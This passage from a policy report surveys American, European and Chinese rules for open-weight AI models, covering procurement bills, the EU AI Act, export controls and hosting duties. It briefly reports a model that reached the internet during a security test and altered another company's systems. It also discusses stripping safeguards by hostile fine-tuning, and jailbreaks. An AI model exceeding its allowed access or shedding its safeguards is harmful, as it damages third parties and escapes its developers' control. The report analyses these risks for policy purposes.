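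MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign went too far, because opposing a ban is no reason to oppose testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and did so in October. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the closed version but exempting its successor because anyone can download it. This is a good objection to the exemption, at least for American developers, because the US government can regulate them and a review before release would come while they could still decide not to publish the weights.

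### Chinese models in American offices

The administration also considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open models. It backed off after Silicon Valley objected, according to a New York Times account in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* (2026). Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a slower approach, in which the administration uses purchasing rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure to persuade American companies to drop the models.

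Federal purchasing rules had left room for open models. A December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set terms for buying language models but did not apply them to models under free, open-source licences. Agencies were only told to check such models before using them. Two proposals in Congress are much stricter, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains:

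| Proposal | Who it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act, introduced 1 October 2026 | All federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Defense Department | Models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and models derived from them |

Both were still proposals in mid-October. By then the House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate version was a committee text, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

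The Senate text defines a derived model as one based substantially on a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. That would stop a supplier from avoiding the restriction by renaming Qwen. It could also cover the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, even though Meta built the original Llama model. The definition is hard to enforce if a supplier does not know or will not say where its model came from.

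On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report centred on the difficulty of finding Chinese open-weight models in products. A model is harder to find than a Huawei radio on a phone mast because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's 12 recommendations include a list of the AI components in each product, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American open-weight initiative.

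The committees also cite recent break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This looks more serious than the LAMEHUG case from 2025. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

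The administration has discussed a milder measure for private companies. It might require them to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for instance, uses Qwen for customer service. Disclosure would help customers and officials learn where the models are used, though companies must first know what their suppliers use.

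The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The FIREWALL Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Section 1651 may have better prospects, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, but negotiators can still drop it from the final text. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. MacCarthy wants Congress to go further and make safety reviews permanent and mandatory for both open and closed models.

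### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI published gpt-oss. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models such as QwQ-32B comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, in August 2026.

Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their model has what the Act calls systemic risk.

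| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Waived | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Waived | Required |
| A policy for respecting copyright | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and security | Does not apply | Required |

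The reasoning is that publishing a model already reveals much of what the documents would. It reveals less about the training data, so the duty to summarise that data remains.

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. QwQ-32B's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, but the licences for Llama, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 probably would not.

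The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. The rough estimates of training computation given earlier for Llama and DeepSeek show how much depends on the counting:

Llama 3.1 405B: 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 3.6 times the threshold

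DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10²⁴, or 0.97 times the threshold

V4-Pro is the much stronger model, but its main training falls just under the threshold. Later stages such as reinforcement learning also count and would probably push it over. But as developers become more efficient, more capable models will fit under a fixed threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but only if it notices that this is happening.

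The duties for systemic risk apply equally to open and closed models, but they are harder to meet for open ones. Developers can test an open model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. After release, they have few ways to learn about incidents on other people's computers. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

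In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. The proposal would mainly delay deadlines for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, and would not change the open-source conditions for general-purpose models.

### China

China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers charge low prices despite heavy losses. The report quotes researchers at a state academy who favour combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users would find it hard to leave. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also links China's open models to its industrial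 strength. Both accounts come from a rival government, but the State Council's support for open source is public policy.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so publishing weights for foreigners to download does not seem to trigger these duties by itself. However, the developers of the leading models also run chatbots in China, which do trigger them.

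The assessments mostly cover content, including political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A non-binding safety framework from September 2025 also covers weapons and loss of control. None of these measures provides a public test of what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

China also limits the use of foreign weights at home. Under guidance from early 2024, companies were to build public services only on models registered with the authorities. The rule doesn't cover private copies, so a Chinese programmer can download Llama, but a company would find it harder to run a public chatbot on it.

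China's official support for open release may not last. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could slow the supply of new Chinese weights more than any American measure, but they would not affect the models people already have.

### What each rule can reach

Governments can regulate open-weight models before the weights are public, when people obtain or run them, or after someone has changed them. Foreign weights are available everywhere, which weakens each kind of rule differently.

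A government could set a release threshold, forbidding developers to publish models above a certain level of danger, much as Concordia AI and Z.ai propose that developers withhold such models voluntarily. Such a rule binds developers that are based in that country or want to do business there. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, and Alibaba has good commercial reasons to comply. But a developer can also try to avoid the rules by excluding users in the places they cover. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model that handles images, gives no rights to people and companies based in the EU. The files remained on the internet, so the exclusion limited legal use more than access.

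A threshold based on training computation might also miss a jump in capability like GLM-5.3's, which came from post-training alone. Tests of what a model can do would catch it.

Export controls have so far worked mainly on closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that restricted the export of some closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off GLM-5.3 for all its users, because its weights are published.

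The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. A ban on exporting American open weights would have the same problem, since users could switch to models from Moonshot or Alibaba.

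Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, would not remove its models from the internet. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu, but it still developed and published GLM-5.3.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips may be one, because developers need them before they have any weights to publish. Access to closed models may be another, if Chinese developers depend on distilling them. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October and said they had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract by 90% to 99%. These measures might slow the development of new open models, but they can't restrict models that have already been released.

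Duties on hosting platforms are more promising, because they can apply to foreign models too. MacCarthy points out that American law can cover Hugging Face, where people find the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers to run them. A sceptic he quotes replies that weights spread worldwide within minutes of release. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to shut down.

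NTIA observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal orders have more effect. Many attackers would have to rent a server to run GLM-5.3, but they could run gpt-oss-20b on a laptop without a host. Platform duties would therefore work best on the largest open models, which are also the most dangerous. They would not reach a criminal who rents servers in an uncooperative country, or a state that has its own servers.

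The duties also need not amount to a ban. Requiring hosts to watch for hacking and verify customers who ask for help with it would address the gap that Epoch AI's Firefox experiment exposed. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also looks to the firms that provide access. Axios reports that the administration considered a stricter rule, which would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can guarantee that a model has no hidden faults, so cautious companies would probably treat such a rule as a ban.

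Governments could hold the person who removes a model's safeguards liable instead of the original developer. The EU's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This threshold suits companies that substantially rebuild a model, but removing safeguards takes far less computation. The longest hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% of the original training, roughly 600 times below the EU's threshold. A lower threshold would cover more harmful changes, but also thousands of students and small companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. A law could instead make it an offence to distribute a model altered for a criminal purpose. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the uploader intended, and many uploaders are anonymous or abroad.

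### The dispute over restriction

Opponents of restriction point out that closed models are vulnerable too, through jailbreaks and fine-tuning services. NTIA agrees but adds that open models have far fewer protections overall. MacCarthy, by contrast, argues that if regulators expect safeguards on closed models even though some people defeat them, safeguards shouldn't be left out of open models just because people can remove them.

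The competition argument for open models is that they let smaller companies build products without depending on a few suppliers, and that restricting American ones might hand the market to China. An article on the law and policy site Just Security predicts that governments, universities and startups would build on Chinese models instead, because few could afford to train their own. This is a strong objection to banning American open weights, but a weaker one to a 30-day review, which would delay a release without forbidding it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios, however, that the exemption itself could help Chinese open-source companies.

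The effect on research is a narrower reason for caution. Most of the studies of emergent misalignment and reasoning described earlier used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, far behind the frontier, so a rule for only the most capable models would not affect that work. But unless the rule guaranteed access for vetted researchers, it would prevent outsiders from checking whether findings from small models hold for the strongest ones.

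The main argument for restriction is that release is irreversible, so a government that waits for a disaster cannot withdraw the model that caused it. The House committees add that open models are catching up with closed ones in the capabilities that matter most. They cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which was then five months old, and say that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

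GLM-5.3 came from Beijing, so an American rule restricting the release of open weights would not have stopped it, and might have left defenders with fewer American alternatives. Just Security published an article warning that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

MacCarthy answers that a law can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, and compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control. The comparison is imperfect because a weapon cannot be copied as easily as a model can. His other example, child sexual abuse material, is closer. Those files also cross borders easily, but the law still keeps them off mainstream sites and lets police pursue people who share them. A ban on certain models could similarly keep them away from casual users, though probably not from a foreign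 intelligence service.

He concedes that a single country cannot solve the problem of foreign developers and servers, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. Talks between the two governments on AI safety were due to begin in September 2026. He argues that if the US reviewed all models sold or hosted in the country, it would have something to offer China in return for similar rules, and that the exemption loses it this bargaining position.

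American restrictions could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. A review limited to tests for serious dangers, with a deadline and a right of appeal, would probably be easier to defend in court than a general power to refuse publication.
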